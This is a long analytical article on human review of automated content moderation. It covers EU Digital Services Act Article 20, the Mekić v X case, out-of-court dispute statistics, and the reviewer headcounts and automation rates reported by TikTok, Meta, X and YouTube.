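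The deadlines put more pressure on a company than the oversight clause does. Platforms originally had 36 hours to remove a post after a court order or government notice, and 24 hours to remove an intimate image after a complaint. Amendments in force since 20 February 2026 cut these limits to three hours and two hours. A company can meet them by keeping enough staff on duty day and night or, more cheaply, by letting software carry out the orders. Staff in the country may also face prison for refusing an order, which leaves a reviewer little freedom to correct a bad one. The Disruptive Competition Project, which opposes such laws, reports that the government threatened to jail Twitter executives unless the company removed tweets criticizing the government.

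## The EU rule that complaints may not be decided by automation alone

India's oversight clause applies to the software that finds and removes posts. The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms fully automate that stage and requires human involvement only when a user complains. This requirement, in Article 20, has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to most others since February 2024.

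### Who can complain, and about what

Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, users can complain when a platform removes a post, shows it to fewer people, suspends an account or stops a user from earning money from content. Someone who reports a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Both the person who uploaded the brawl video and a bystander who wanted it removed could therefore use the procedure. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than 10 million euros in turnover or assets are exempt, unless they run a very large platform.

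Users have at least six months to complain, from the day the platform informs them of its decision. Complaining must be free and possible online. The platform must let users explain and support their complaints, and it must reverse its decision if a complaint gives sufficient grounds. It must also give reasons for its answer. If someone frequently files complaints that are obviously unfounded, the platform must warn that person and then stop processing their complaints for a while.

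Paragraph 6 requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automation alone. The DSA does not define "appropriately qualified" or set a minimum time per complaint.

The rule on complaints does not extend to the original decision to restrict a post. Recital 54, a paragraph in the law's preamble, mentions platforms that restrict posts "exclusively by automated means". The platform must disclose any use of automation in its statement of reasons, but no person needs to have seen the post. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?*, concludes that EU law shifts part of the responsibility for human review onto users, who have to ask for it. Many users will not ask, and in the spring of 2020 uploaders appealed only about 3% of YouTube's removals.

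### Does a person have to read every complaint?

Lawyers disagree about what paragraph 6 requires. It could mean that a person must examine each complaint before the platform answers it, or that people must supervise the complaint system while software decides ordinary cases.

Griffin and Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog that supervising the system is enough. They point out that "supervision" suggests a higher-level role than deciding each case. They also rely on Recital 58, under which complaint systems should be "subject to human review where automated means are used". Grammatically, "subject to human review" applies to the system, not the individual complaint.

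Article 20(6) is harder to reconcile with this view. It applies the requirement to "the decisions", meaning the reasoned answers that platforms send to individual complainants. If software writes an answer that nobody reviews, that answer seems to rest solely on automated means, even if an expert later checks a sample of similar ones. A court can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it.

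Griffin and Stallman also observe that all moderation systems combine people and machines, because engineers design the software and human decisions train it. That is true, but it creates a problem for their interpretation. If designing and training the software counted as human involvement, no complaint decision would be solely automated, and the ban would prohibit nothing. Supervision must therefore involve more than designing and training the software.

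Human supervision may not require a full examination of every complaint. A senior doctor who supervises junior colleagues does not examine each patient, but can step in at any time and is responsible for the result. Similarly, a platform's software might draft the answers and refer uncertain complaints to staff, who could change any answer before it was sent. It is uncertain whether this would satisfy Article 20, and the EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on this.

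### Expert samples or individual review

Griffin and Stallman's main argument is practical. They cite a three-month period in which YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments. Even if users challenged only a small share of such decisions, they argue, reviewing the complaints would require an enormous workforce. The reviewers would probably be rushed and might simply confirm the software's decisions, partly because of automation bias. The DSA does almost nothing to regulate these workers' pay, training or conditions, which Griffin and Stallman find remarkable if the law depends on them.

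Griffin and Stallman propose that policy experts check samples of decisions instead. The experts would need to see what triggered each automated decision. If a classifier confused news reports about terrorism with terrorist recruitment, for example, a reviewer could identify the features that distinguish the two. Experts could also move resources to urgent subjects, such as false claims before a close election, and watch for groups that coordinate their complaints to manipulate the system.

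Suppose a platform receives a million complaints a month, and software acting alone would decide 10% of them wrongly. Spending three minutes on each complaint would take human reviewers 50,000 hours a month, the work of about 360 full-time staff. If the reviewers corrected half of the software's mistakes and made none of their own, they would fix 50,000 decisions a month.

Now suppose that experts spend 15 minutes on each of a random 1% of complaints. This takes 2,500 hours, or about 18 full-time reviewers, and finds about 1,000 wrong decisions. Correcting only those would help few users. But if engineers can repair the faults that cause half of all mistakes, there will also be 50,000 fewer wrong decisions in every later month, for a twentieth of the labour.

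The totals are the same, but different users benefit. Under sampling, a user affected by an isolated mistake has only a one in a hundred chance of having an expert see the complaint. The platform would also have to sample complaints in small languages much more heavily. If it receives 500 complaints a month in Slovak, a 1% sample includes only five, too few to reveal most faults.

Griffin and Stallman support individual review for account bans, and they want the user to be able to communicate with a moderator, not just have the file looked at again. If a classifier contributed to a wrongful ban, the reviewer should also check and relabel the training examples behind the error. This combination is attractive as policy because it puts expensive human attention where mistakes do the most damage. It is weaker as an interpretation of Article 20, because paragraph 6 does not distinguish between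 a banned account and a hidden comment.

### Replies from human rights law

Human rights belong to individuals, so sampling is hard to defend as a user's only safeguard. A fix that prevents the same mistake next month doesn't help someone whose lawful post stays down.

Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints in a non-arbitrary way. The European Court of Human Rights has also described what makes a decision non-arbitrary. In *Lupeni Greek Catholic Parish v. Romania* (2016), it looked for an analysis of the facts and the applicable law, supported by convincing reasons. A platform that sends every complainant the same automated refusal falls well short of that. The United Nations' special rapporteur on freedom of expression and the Council of Europe have both called on platforms to offer human review of moderation decisions.

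Poland challenged the EU's Copyright Directive, which in effect requires large platforms to filter uploads for protected works. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice upheld this requirement, partly because users whose lawful uploads were blocked could complain and have a person review the decision. The court treated this review as one of the safeguards for freedom of expression.

These arguments have limits. The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, and most of the judgments concern courts and public authorities, not companies answering millions of complaints. Speed also matters for news, which the Strasbourg court called a "perishable commodity" in *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), and a journalist might prefer a correct automated answer within an hour to a human one next week. When Instagram suspended the No Kings Coalition, an automated review lifted the suspension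 in about an hour. Sampling may also reveal discrimination better, since a reviewer who sees one complaint at a time can easily miss that a classifier treats one group's posts more harshly.

Proportionality, the principle that a restriction should be no more severe than necessary, offers a way to combine these concerns. A heavier penalty calls for a more careful procedure, so human rights law supports individual review most strongly for account bans and much less strongly for a comment that a platform has moved down the page. Griffin and Stallman also want individual review for account bans. They disagree with its defenders mainly about the many cases in between, such as the removal of a news video or a political joke that its author cannot get restored.

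### How other EU laws word the requirement

Three other EU laws involve people in automated decisions, and each applies the requirement at a different point.

| Law | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20(6) | A user complains about a moderation decision | Supervision by qualified staff, and no decision by automation alone |
| Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | A user disputes the blocking or removal of an upload | Human review of the decision |
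| Terrorist Content Regulation, Article 5(3) | A platform uses technical measures against terrorist content | Safeguards, in particular "human oversight and verification" |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | An automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | A ban on purely automated decisions, with exceptions that require safeguards |

The Copyright Directive is the clearest, stating that decisions to block or remove uploads "shall be subject to human review". The EU adopted it in 2019, three years before the DSA, so the DSA's lawmakers had a model for requiring review of individual decisions and chose looser words. This supports Griffin and Stallman's interpretation. Under the Terrorist Content Regulation, people must check the software whether or not anyone complains.

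The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, could matter more in practice, since the DSA leaves its protections in place. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's production of a score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. By analogy, Article 22 of the GDPR might still apply to a platform whose reviewers approve nearly everything a classifier recommends.

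Article 22, however, allows purely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract or if the person has explicitly consented, though in either case the person can demand human intervention. It also allows them when a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. A platform could argue that the DSA is such a law and that Article 20 supplies the safeguard. If a court accepted this, Article 20 would have to protect the individual effectively. That would make it harder to defend a complaint system in which most users never reach a person.

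### Danny Mekić against X

A case in Amsterdam tested several of these rights. In October 2023, the Dutch researcher Danny Mekić posted about a controversial EU proposal on detecting child abuse material. X's software wrongly associated the post with child sexual exploitation and, without telling him, restricted his account so that he was harder to find through search. This practice is often called shadow banning. When Mekić asked what had happened, X sent him uninformative standard replies.

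The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Mekić in two judgments in July 2024. In the first, under the GDPR, it found that X had made a purely automated decision that significantly affected Mekić, who used the account professionally. The court ordered X to explain how it had reached the decision, with a penalty of 4,000 euros for each day of delay.

In the other judgment, the court found that X had breached two articles of the DSA by failing to give Mekić a proper statement of reasons and failing to provide an adequate point of contact. Under Article 12, the point of contact may not rely solely on automated tools. The court also rejected a contract term that X had used to justify restricting access as it pleased. It awarded Mekić, a paying subscriber, 1.87 euros for the period in which he had not received the full service.

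These findings show how a platform can undermine the right to complain before anyone uses it. Users cannot challenge a restriction they do not know about, and shadow bans are easy to overlook. Because the findings are based on other provisions, they do not settle how much human involvement Article 20(6) requires.

The GDPR judgment may also help fewer people than it appears to. The court found that the restriction affected Mekić significantly, largely because he used the account professionally. A court might decide differently about someone who only posts holiday photographs. The daily penalty gave X a reason to answer this particular request, but few users will go to court for 1.87 euros.

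### What an independent body found

Users who disagree with a platform can also turn to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, which Article 21 of the DSA introduced. National regulators certify these bodies. Their decisions do not bind the platform, but the platform must engage with the bodies in good faith. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees.

The *Transparency Report* from Appeals Centre Europe (2026) contains the largest published set of results here, covering April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes and accepted about 12,400 of them. It asks the platform for the disputed post, and its staff then judge whether the platform applied its own rules correctly. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour without judging the merits.

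The Centre decided 1,714 disputes against the platform after seeing the content and 1,193 in the platform's favour, an overturn rate of 59% on the merits. It also made 7,378 default decisions. Counting the defaults as overturns would raise the rate to 88%, but that figure would mostly reflect how often platforms failed to supply content.

The table separates the disputes by type. The Centre gives approximate totals for some types, and the figures for defaults on accounts come from subtracting the figures for the other types.

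| Dispute about | Content reviewed | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| A removed post | 591 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| A post left up | 2,160 | 63% | about 1,100 |

Independent review was rarest in disputes over accounts, where users had the most to lose. The Centre could judge the merits in only about 3% of these disputes, compared with about a third of those over removed posts. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. A post that is still online is easier to check, because the Centre can follow the user's link if the platform does not respond.

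According to the Centre, platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content, or send only the short biography from the user's profile. There may be legitimate reasons for this in some cases, since most of the suspended accounts had supposedly broken rules about accounts, and a ban for operating a network of fake profiles may not depend on any one post. But the platform could then send other evidence. Without any evidence, the Centre cannot tell whether the ban was justified, and the user receives a favourable decision that may not restore the account.

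The Centre also does not handle disputes about alleged child abuse material, so it could not have helped the many users who told the Oversight Board that Meta had falsely accused them of posting it.

### Results by platform

The next table gives results by platform for disputes in which the Centre saw the content. It has no results for removed YouTube posts.

| | Eligible disputes of all types | Removed posts: overturned | Posts left up: overturned |
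|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5,194 | 55% of 341 | 55% of 599 |
| Instagram | 4,955 | 47% of 167 | 71% of 770 |
| TikTok | 1,738 | 49% of 83 | 63% of 564 |
| YouTube | 488 | – | 53% of 227 |

Like other overturn rates, these percentages are not error rates. They cover only cases brought by users who knew the Centre existed, and platforms may have been more willing to send content in some cases than in others.

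The disputes over posts left up are a particularly selective sample. Three civil society organisations, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted more than 1,000 of those the Centre reviewed, or nearly half. They looked for hate speech that platforms had failed to remove, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of their cases, compared with roughly 58% of the others. Instagram's higher rate could therefore reflect where these groups searched as much as how Instagram moderates.

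The organisations' cases are still useful because they reveal failures that a random sample might miss. The Slovak group digiQ reported attacks on Roma people, migrants and religious minorities. The Centre found a violation in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed. Most involved hate speech in Slovak that platforms' filters had missed or the platforms had not assessed at all. Errors in a language with relatively few speakers may be too few to affect a platform's average error rate.

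Whether platforms remove too much or too little also seems to depend on the rule. For restricted goods and services, the Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of the 19 decisions to leave a post up. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of 77 removals and 70% of 1,433 decisions to leave a post up. The samples are selective, but they suggest that platforms enforce the first rule too strictly and the second too loosely. Adding reviewers might not correct both problems if the rules or the software's thresholds caused them.

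The results are weak evidence of how well people handle complaints under Article 20, because users can go directly to a dispute settlement body without complaining to the platform first. An overturned decision may therefore be an automated one that no employee reviewed. To assess human review under Article 20, researchers would need to know which disputed decisions had already gone through the platform's complaint system and whether a person had reviewed them there.

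Winning a dispute also does not guarantee a remedy. In December 2025, a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre found in the photographer's favour, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. But the Centre made more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' cases and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Its decisions took 65 days on average, so a user who wins may get a post back long after its audience has lost interest.

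Platforms also dispute what the law covers. YouTube maintains that comments fall outside the DSA, according to Appeals Centre Europe. Comments made up about 99% of the videos and comments that YouTube removed in the three months Griffin and Stallman cite. If YouTube is right, users have no right under Article 20 to complain about most of its removals.

### Enforcement against Meta

The European Commission has so far enforced the appeals duty by negotiation. On 24 October 2025, it announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. The appeals process did not let users explain why they disagreed or attach supporting evidence, EUbusiness reported. The Commission investigated with the help of Coimisiún na Meán, the regulator in Ireland,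 where Meta has its European headquarters.

Human review is limited when the reviewer sees only the post and the rule, because the reviewer then has little more to work with than the software had. An explanation from the user can change the result, for instance by showing that an apparent threat is a song lyric or that a bloody photograph comes from a news report.

The Commission made changes offered by Meta legally binding on 30 November 2026, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out. It will add a text box to its appeals form and let users attach up to three files, The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports. Users will also be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of the previous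 11 to 20. The shorter route matters for complaints too, because people who give up before reporting a post never receive a decision they can challenge.

Meta avoided a fine and said that the changes would allow "more detailed appeals", according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier*. The Commission closed this part of its investigation but is continuing others, including those on deceptive advertising and the visibility of political content. It can still fine Meta if the company breaks its binding commitments.

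The published commitments on appeals cover what users can submit, but not who must read it, how long that person should spend or how many complaints software may answer. A large language model could read the text box and the attached files, perhaps more carefully than a hurried contractor. But if it also decided the complaint without human supervision, Meta would breach Article 20(6) under either interpretation. Meta has already given language models about half of its review requests, so how it staffs EU complaints matters more than the design of the form.

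The Commission has used the same approach with the online marketplace AliExpress, accepting commitments in June 2025 on several subjects, including the company's internal complaint system (*Commission makes AliExpress' commitments under the Digital Services Act binding*, 2025). Negotiated commitments can bring changes sooner than years of litigation over a fine. They also mean that no court has had to decide what supervision by qualified staff requires.

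The DSA's first fine, which the Commission imposed on X, did not concern complaints either, but the decision shows how the Commission might examine human review of them. The Commission calculated that X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for a verified account, too little to check someone's identity properly, according to *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). Judging a complaint is a different task, and some complaints take only seconds to resolve, but the Commission did consider whether reviewers had enough time to do the job, not just whether a human was involved.

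## Reviewer numbers in Europe: TikTok and other platforms

How long a reviewer can spend on each case depends partly on how many reviewers the platform has. Under Article 42 of the DSA, services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish every six months how many people moderate content for the EU, broken down by official language. They must also describe those people's qualifications, training and support. The count includes staff who handle reports of illegal content and complaints under Article 20. Seventeen platforms and two search engines published their first reports by November 2023, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023).

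The DSA sets no minimum number of reviewers. In *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, a reply to a European Parliament member's question about TikTok, Virkkunen (2025) wrote that the DSA "does not prescribe any specific rules" on moderation resources, but that very large platforms must still reduce the serious risks their services create and have enough resources to do so. Article 35 lists moderation resources among the things a platform may have to adapt to reduce those risks. The Commission could therefore object that a platform has too few Polish-speaking reviewers, but it would have to show that the shortage left a serious risk unaddressed, whereas a regulator enforcing a quota like China's would only have to count reviewers.

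Platforms have disclosed little about training despite the duty to describe it. Meta's reports from 2023 to 2025 repeat almost the same paragraphs. They mention "several weeks of training" for people who review allegedly illegal content, but they include no test results. X was more specific in 2024 and included a table of how long its moderators had been in their current roles. About a third had been in them for less than a year. The table's rows add up to 1,329 people, although X gives its total as 1,275.

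### What British law says about resources

The UK's Online Safety Act also lets companies decide how many reviewers to use. Since March 2025, it has required platforms to take proportionate measures against illegal content, and the regulator, Ofcom, recommends measures in its codes of practice. Under the code on illegal content, large platforms (those with more than 7 million monthly UK users) and smaller ones with several kinds of risk should set targets for the speed and accuracy of their moderation. They should also train their moderators and give moderation teams enough resources to meet the targets, taking into account sudden surges in harmful posts and the languages their UK users speak. Platforms can comply with the Act by following the code or by meeting their duties in some other way.

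Ofcom does not say how much moderation people should do. Its closest guidance is that when software matches uploads with known child abuse images, people should check an appropriate proportion of the matches. Users have a right to complain, but unlike the DSA, the Act does not ban companies from deciding complaints by automation alone. A company that replaced reviewers with a model could therefore comply if it still met its targets, which it largely sets itself.

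### The published counts

The table shows how many reviewers three companies have reported under the DSA. The early TikTok figures come from TikTok (2023), Euronews (2024) and The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025), and the later ones come from Social Media Today. TikTok's figure for early 2025 is calculated from a reported fall of 26% since September 2023, and its figure for late 2025 from a reported rise of 64 in the following half-year. Meta's figures up to mid-2025 are sums of the numbers in its reports' language tables.

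| Period | TikTok, for the EU | Meta, for EU languages | X, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reports, autumn 2023 | 6,125 | 1,238 | 2,294 |
| To December 2023 (TikTok) or March 2024 (Meta) | 6,287 | 1,278 | – |
| To June 2024 (TikTok) or September 2024 (Meta, X) | 6,354 | 5,548 | 1,275 |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 5,807 | – | – |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | about 4,530 | 7,932 | – |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 3,674 | about 7,700 | 1,059 |
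| Jan–Jun 2026 | 3,738 | about 5,900 | – |

YouTube reported 16,974 reviewers in 2023, about twice as many as TikTok and X combined. Many of its reviewers of English or Spanish videos presumably also serve viewers outside Europe.

The columns can't be compared. TikTok counts people dedicated to EU content, including 395 in 2023 who reviewed profiles and photos and needed no particular language. Meta leaves reviewers who need no particular language out of its table and reports a worldwide pool of them separately. X counts its whole moderation team. According to X's report from 2024, its teams work on cases from around the world, although Social Media Today describes the fall to 1,059 as a decline in staff "for the EU". The report suggests that DutchNews.nl was right to call X's 2,294 people in 2023 a global team.

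Even Meta's own figures cannot be compared from one report to the next. Between the reports for March and September 2024, its Spanish-language reviewers rose from 147 to 2,325 and its Portuguese-language reviewers from 45 to 1,122. Meta (2024) gives no reason, but the most likely one is that Meta began to count teams that also serve Latin America. The total for the other 22 languages nearly doubled, from 1,086 to 2,101, and the worldwide pool for content that needs no language skills grew from just under 2,500 to around 5,400. The September report also omits Meta's earlier statement that it had about 15,000 reviewers worldwide. With so many changes at once, a new definition of who counts as a reviewer seems more likely than mass hiring.

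Meta listed no Irish-language reviewers in 2023, 39 in its April 2024 report and none again that September. TikTok's 2023 figures for each language add up to 5,827, but it had only 5,730 language reviewers, because people who cover several languages are counted more than once. For example, a single team handled Czech, Slovak and Slovenian content. INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate, found in its *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* that reports from late 2024 and early 2025 still varied considerably in completeness and usefulness. According to the European Commission, platforms have used a common EU template since early 2026. This should make later counts easier to follow.

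The declines at X and TikTok are too large for such details to explain. X's team shrank by 54% in about two years, with Social Media Today reporting an intermediate count of 1,849. TikTok's EU count rose slightly until mid-2024 and then fell by 41%. Over the period these counts cover, TikTok's monthly EU users increased from about 136 million to 189 million, so it now has roughly 51,000 users per reviewer, up from 22,000.

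Meta's most recent drop in reviewers is also probably real. Its count fell by almost a quarter within six months, according to Social Media Today, while the company was replacing reviewers with language models. But in mid-2025, two-thirds of the reviewers in Meta's table worked in Spanish or Portuguese. If most of the cuts were in those teams, Latin American users may have lost more human review than Europeans did.

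### TikTok's cuts in Berlin and London

In summer 2025, TikTok moved to close its trust and safety team in Berlin, about 150 people who moderated German-language content. The trade union ver.di said AI and outside contractors would take over their work, and organised strikes for severance pay and longer notice periods. TikTok said the plan would make its operations more efficient.

In August, TikTok announced that several hundred moderation jobs in London were also at risk. British unions later put the number at 439. The work would move to other European offices and to contractors, and AI would do more of it. The Communication Workers Union accused TikTok of putting savings ahead of users' safety, and of making the announcement just before staff were due to vote on union recognition. TikTok replied that it was reorganising worldwide to work faster and more effectively, and that software already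 made about 85% of its removals.

The two sides were partly talking about different things. A high share of automatic removals shows that software does most of the deleting, but it reveals little about the harmful videos that software misses or the difficult ones it passes to people. Those difficult videos made up much of the work of the moderators in Berlin and London. The union's warnings also have a weakness, because they included no error rates for either the moderators or their replacements.

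The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pressed TikTok for evidence that the cuts would not make users less safe. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, was not persuaded and warned of a real risk to users, which TikTok disputed. Former London moderators have taken legal action, alleging that TikTok dismissed them to stop them from unionising. TikTok denies this. The claims concern employment rights, so a ruling for the moderators would not determine how many reviewers the platform needs. In January 2025, before these cuts, Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was monitoring TikTok and would take formal steps "if appropriate".

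TikTok's published counts show that the reductions went beyond its Berlin and London offices. It reported roughly 860 fewer EU reviewers in the second half of 2025 than in the first, while about 590 jobs were at stake in those two offices, and some of the London jobs may not have been in the EU count. It is unclear whether TikTok counts contractors. If it does, moving work from employees to contractors would not have lowered the total, and the fall would mean that fewer people overall were reviewing EU content.

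### Removals without a reviewer

In September 2023, TikTok's software removed 45% of the videos and live streams taken down in the EU for breaking the company's Community Guidelines (1.8 million of 4.0 million). In the first half of 2026, the automated share was 94.1% of about 104 million removals. This comparison exaggerates the change because TikTok began to include comments in the second half of 2025, as Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports. Total removals rose from 27.8 million in the first half of 2025, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), to 112 million in the second half.

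Comments can greatly affect the overall automated share. If 84 million of the 112 million removals were comments, and software made 98% of those removals, then the overall share of 93.8% would mean that software made only about 81% of the other removals.

Figures for particular rules avoid most of this problem, because they predate the inclusion of comments. For posts about mental and behavioural health, including suicide and eating disorders, the automated share rose from 49% in 2023 to 90% in the first half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. For youth safety, it rose from 38% to 77%. Instagram most needed its reviewers for these kinds of content in 2020.

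Another way to see the change is to count the removals that software did not make alone:

Removals involving a person = all removals × (1 − automated share)

That gives about 2.2 million for September 2023 and 6.1 million for the first half of 2026, or about 1.0 million a month. The monthly number of removals involving people therefore fell by more than half, even though the later figure includes comments and the earlier one does not. September 2023 is only one month and may have been unusual. The calculation also leaves out reviewers' work clearing posts and deciding appeals. Still, the fall is larger than the 39% drop in staff over the same period, so the number of these removals per staff member also fell.

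This fits either side's account of the cuts. Better software may have left less for people to do, or TikTok may have let software decide cases that people used to review. Determining which happened requires knowing how many mistakes the software makes in the cases it took over.

### Reviewers for each language

Total staff numbers can hide large differences between languages. In 2023, TikTok had 2,137 reviewers for English and 869 for German, but six each for Estonian and Lithuanian and none for Irish or Maltese. Irish and Maltese users can usually get help in English, which is also an official language in both countries, but Estonians have no such alternative. X's report for mid-2024 lists one person whose main working language is Italian. Its tables do not include Dutch, for which X had one speaker a year earlier.

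Tonneau and colleagues' *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025) compared reviewer numbers by language across YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn. It averaged each platform's reviewer counts from DSA reports published between 2023 and late 2024, and counted an official EU language as having no reviewers if the platform did not report any. YouTube, Meta and TikTok had at least some reviewers for nearly every language, but X, Snapchat and LinkedIn did not. About 16 million EU users of X, 8 million of LinkedIn and 7 million of Snapchat lived in countries where the platform had no reviewers for the national language. On X, the languages without reviewers made up on average 31% of tweets in the countries where they are official.

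For X and YouTube, the study also estimated how much people post in each language. It used the same day of tweets as the hate speech study described earlier, along with a random sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos. Software identified the languages, and the researchers corrected its estimates using labels from native speakers. They could then compare each language with English:

Relative staffing = (reviewers ÷ content in that language) ÷ (English reviewers ÷ English content)

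On X, Arabic and Spanish each had 7% as many reviewers per post as English, and Portuguese had 9%, The Media Leader reports. X had about as many reviewers for Italian as for Bulgarian, although people posted 78 times as much in Italian. On YouTube, most EU languages had more reviewers per video than English, but Spanish and Portuguese did not. The researchers suspect that YouTube underinvests in Latin America.

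The 7% figure probably overstates the gap on X, because the English count includes people who spend part of their time on other languages. The tweets also predate the reviewer counts by at least a year. A platform also needs more reviewers where more posts break the rules, and the amount of content doesn't measure that. But none of this could plausibly explain why X had only one reviewer for Italian. Tonneau and colleagues want platforms to publish the amount of content in each language, how much of it is harmful and how much their reviewers can handle.

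A language model that judges Estonian content well could make up for having only six Estonian reviewers. But someone who knows Estonian has to check the model's judgments, and a platform with no such person would be slow to notice if they were poor.

### Did the duties change investment?

The DSA has not stopped platforms from cutting reviewers. X more than halved its team and TikTok cut its EU staff by two-fifths while both were reporting their numbers every few months. Meta's numbers appeared to grow in 2024 and 2025, but changes in counting make the increase unreliable as evidence of hiring. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) finds that platforms under the same law range from mostly automated decisions at TikTok to almost entirely manual ones at X, which has the smallest team of the four companies discussed here.

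Some of the DSA's duties do create work for people. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) says that people process every formal notice of illegal content, apart from duplicates. Facebook received about 654,000 such notices from users in the first half of 2025. If each took ten minutes, they would take 109,000 hours in total, which is the work of about 109 full-time reviewers at 1,000 hours per half-year. Meta's table lists 7,932 reviewers, so Meta could meet this commitment with about 1.4% of them and cut the rest. YouTube has chosen to rely less on people, and processed 30% of the 742,000 notices it received in the same period with no human involvement, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025).

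Reviewing complaints could require many more people. Meta's report of April 2024 lists 2.3 million complaints about removed Facebook posts and 7.1 million about terminated accounts. At three minutes each, reviewing them all within six months would take about 470 full-time staff for Facebook alone, compared with 1,278 language reviewers for Facebook and Instagram together. But when Facebook or Instagram users complained about restrictions on their own posts or accounts, the median time to a decision was 0.2 hours (12 minutes), down from 28.1 hours in Meta (2023). Reviewers working around the clock could conceivably decide complaints that fast, but it seems more likely that software decided many of them. If so, the complaint duty created far fewer jobs than the number of complaints suggests. TikTok's first report says only that appeals "may be sent to moderators", so software may decide some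 appeals there too.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without the DSA. Reviewer numbers might have fallen even faster, since AI was improving, companies were cutting costs and Musk had taken over X. To estimate the law's effect, researchers would need to compare how reviewer numbers changed in the EU and elsewhere after it took effect. But the language tables began only with the law, and the companies publish no matching series for other regions. Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez, in *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation*, also found large disparities between platforms in reviewers per language. Their study and the one by Tonneau and colleagues describe how platforms distributed their staff, so neither can show how many people the platforms would have employed without the DSA.

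Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers worldwide in 2018, and Meta gave the same round figure in October 2023 and April 2024, so there was no obvious surge as the DSA took effect. However, Meta could have moved people to European languages without changing the total, or repeated an old estimate.

Teams that serve several regions would make even a good comparison between Europe and other regions less reliable. If the DSA led Meta to hire Spanish speakers who also review posts from Mexico, reviewer numbers would rise in both places, and the difference would understate the law's effect. When a company closes a global team, Europe and Latin America can both lose reviewers, and the EU count alone does not show where users will notice the loss.

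## Error rates and automation that platforms report in the EU

The DSA relies on a public database and regular reports to show how many decisions people make and how often a platform gets them wrong, since the number of reviewers does not measure either.

### Two records of the same moderation

The DSA Transparency Database has collected statements of reasons since September 2023, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. For each decision, the platform records why it acted, whether software found the post, and whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. The database does not include the post, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was right. *Trading nuance for scale* notes that the DSA also does not require platforms to record the post's language.

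Platforms used to choose the format of their reports, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) prescribes a common template for data from July 2025 onwards. Platforms must report the total number of measures that software took alone and the total that involved no automation. They must also give the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems, broken down by official EU language, and explain how they calculated these figures. They can choose whether to include information on how accurate their human reviewers are.

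The first standardised reports came out in February 2026, and a second round followed in August. The reports and the database now use the same categories, which the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presented as a way to check one against the other. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Amaury Trujillo, Benedetta Tessa and Stefano Cresci compared the first standardised reports from eight large social platforms with 630 million statements that those platforms submitted to the database in the second half of 2025.

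### Nearly perfect scores

Accuracy, the first of the three required figures, is the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave alone posts that broke no rule. The table gives the overall figures that the platforms reported for automated moderation. The last column, which is not in their reports, shows what share of the tested items must have broken a rule if the three figures describe the same sample.

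| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100% (impossible) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
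| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1.1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

YouTube's figures for user content show an accuracy of almost 99% and a recall close to zero, which is possible if violations are rare. Out of a million items, about 10,800 would have broken a rule. The software would have caught 16 of those and wrongly flagged two or three items that broke no rule. It would still have been right about 98.92% of the million, because nearly all of them were acceptable and it didn't flag them. Software that never flagged anything would have made only about 14 more mistakes, and its accuracy would also round to 98.92%. When violations are this rare, high accuracy is almost no evidence that a system finds them.

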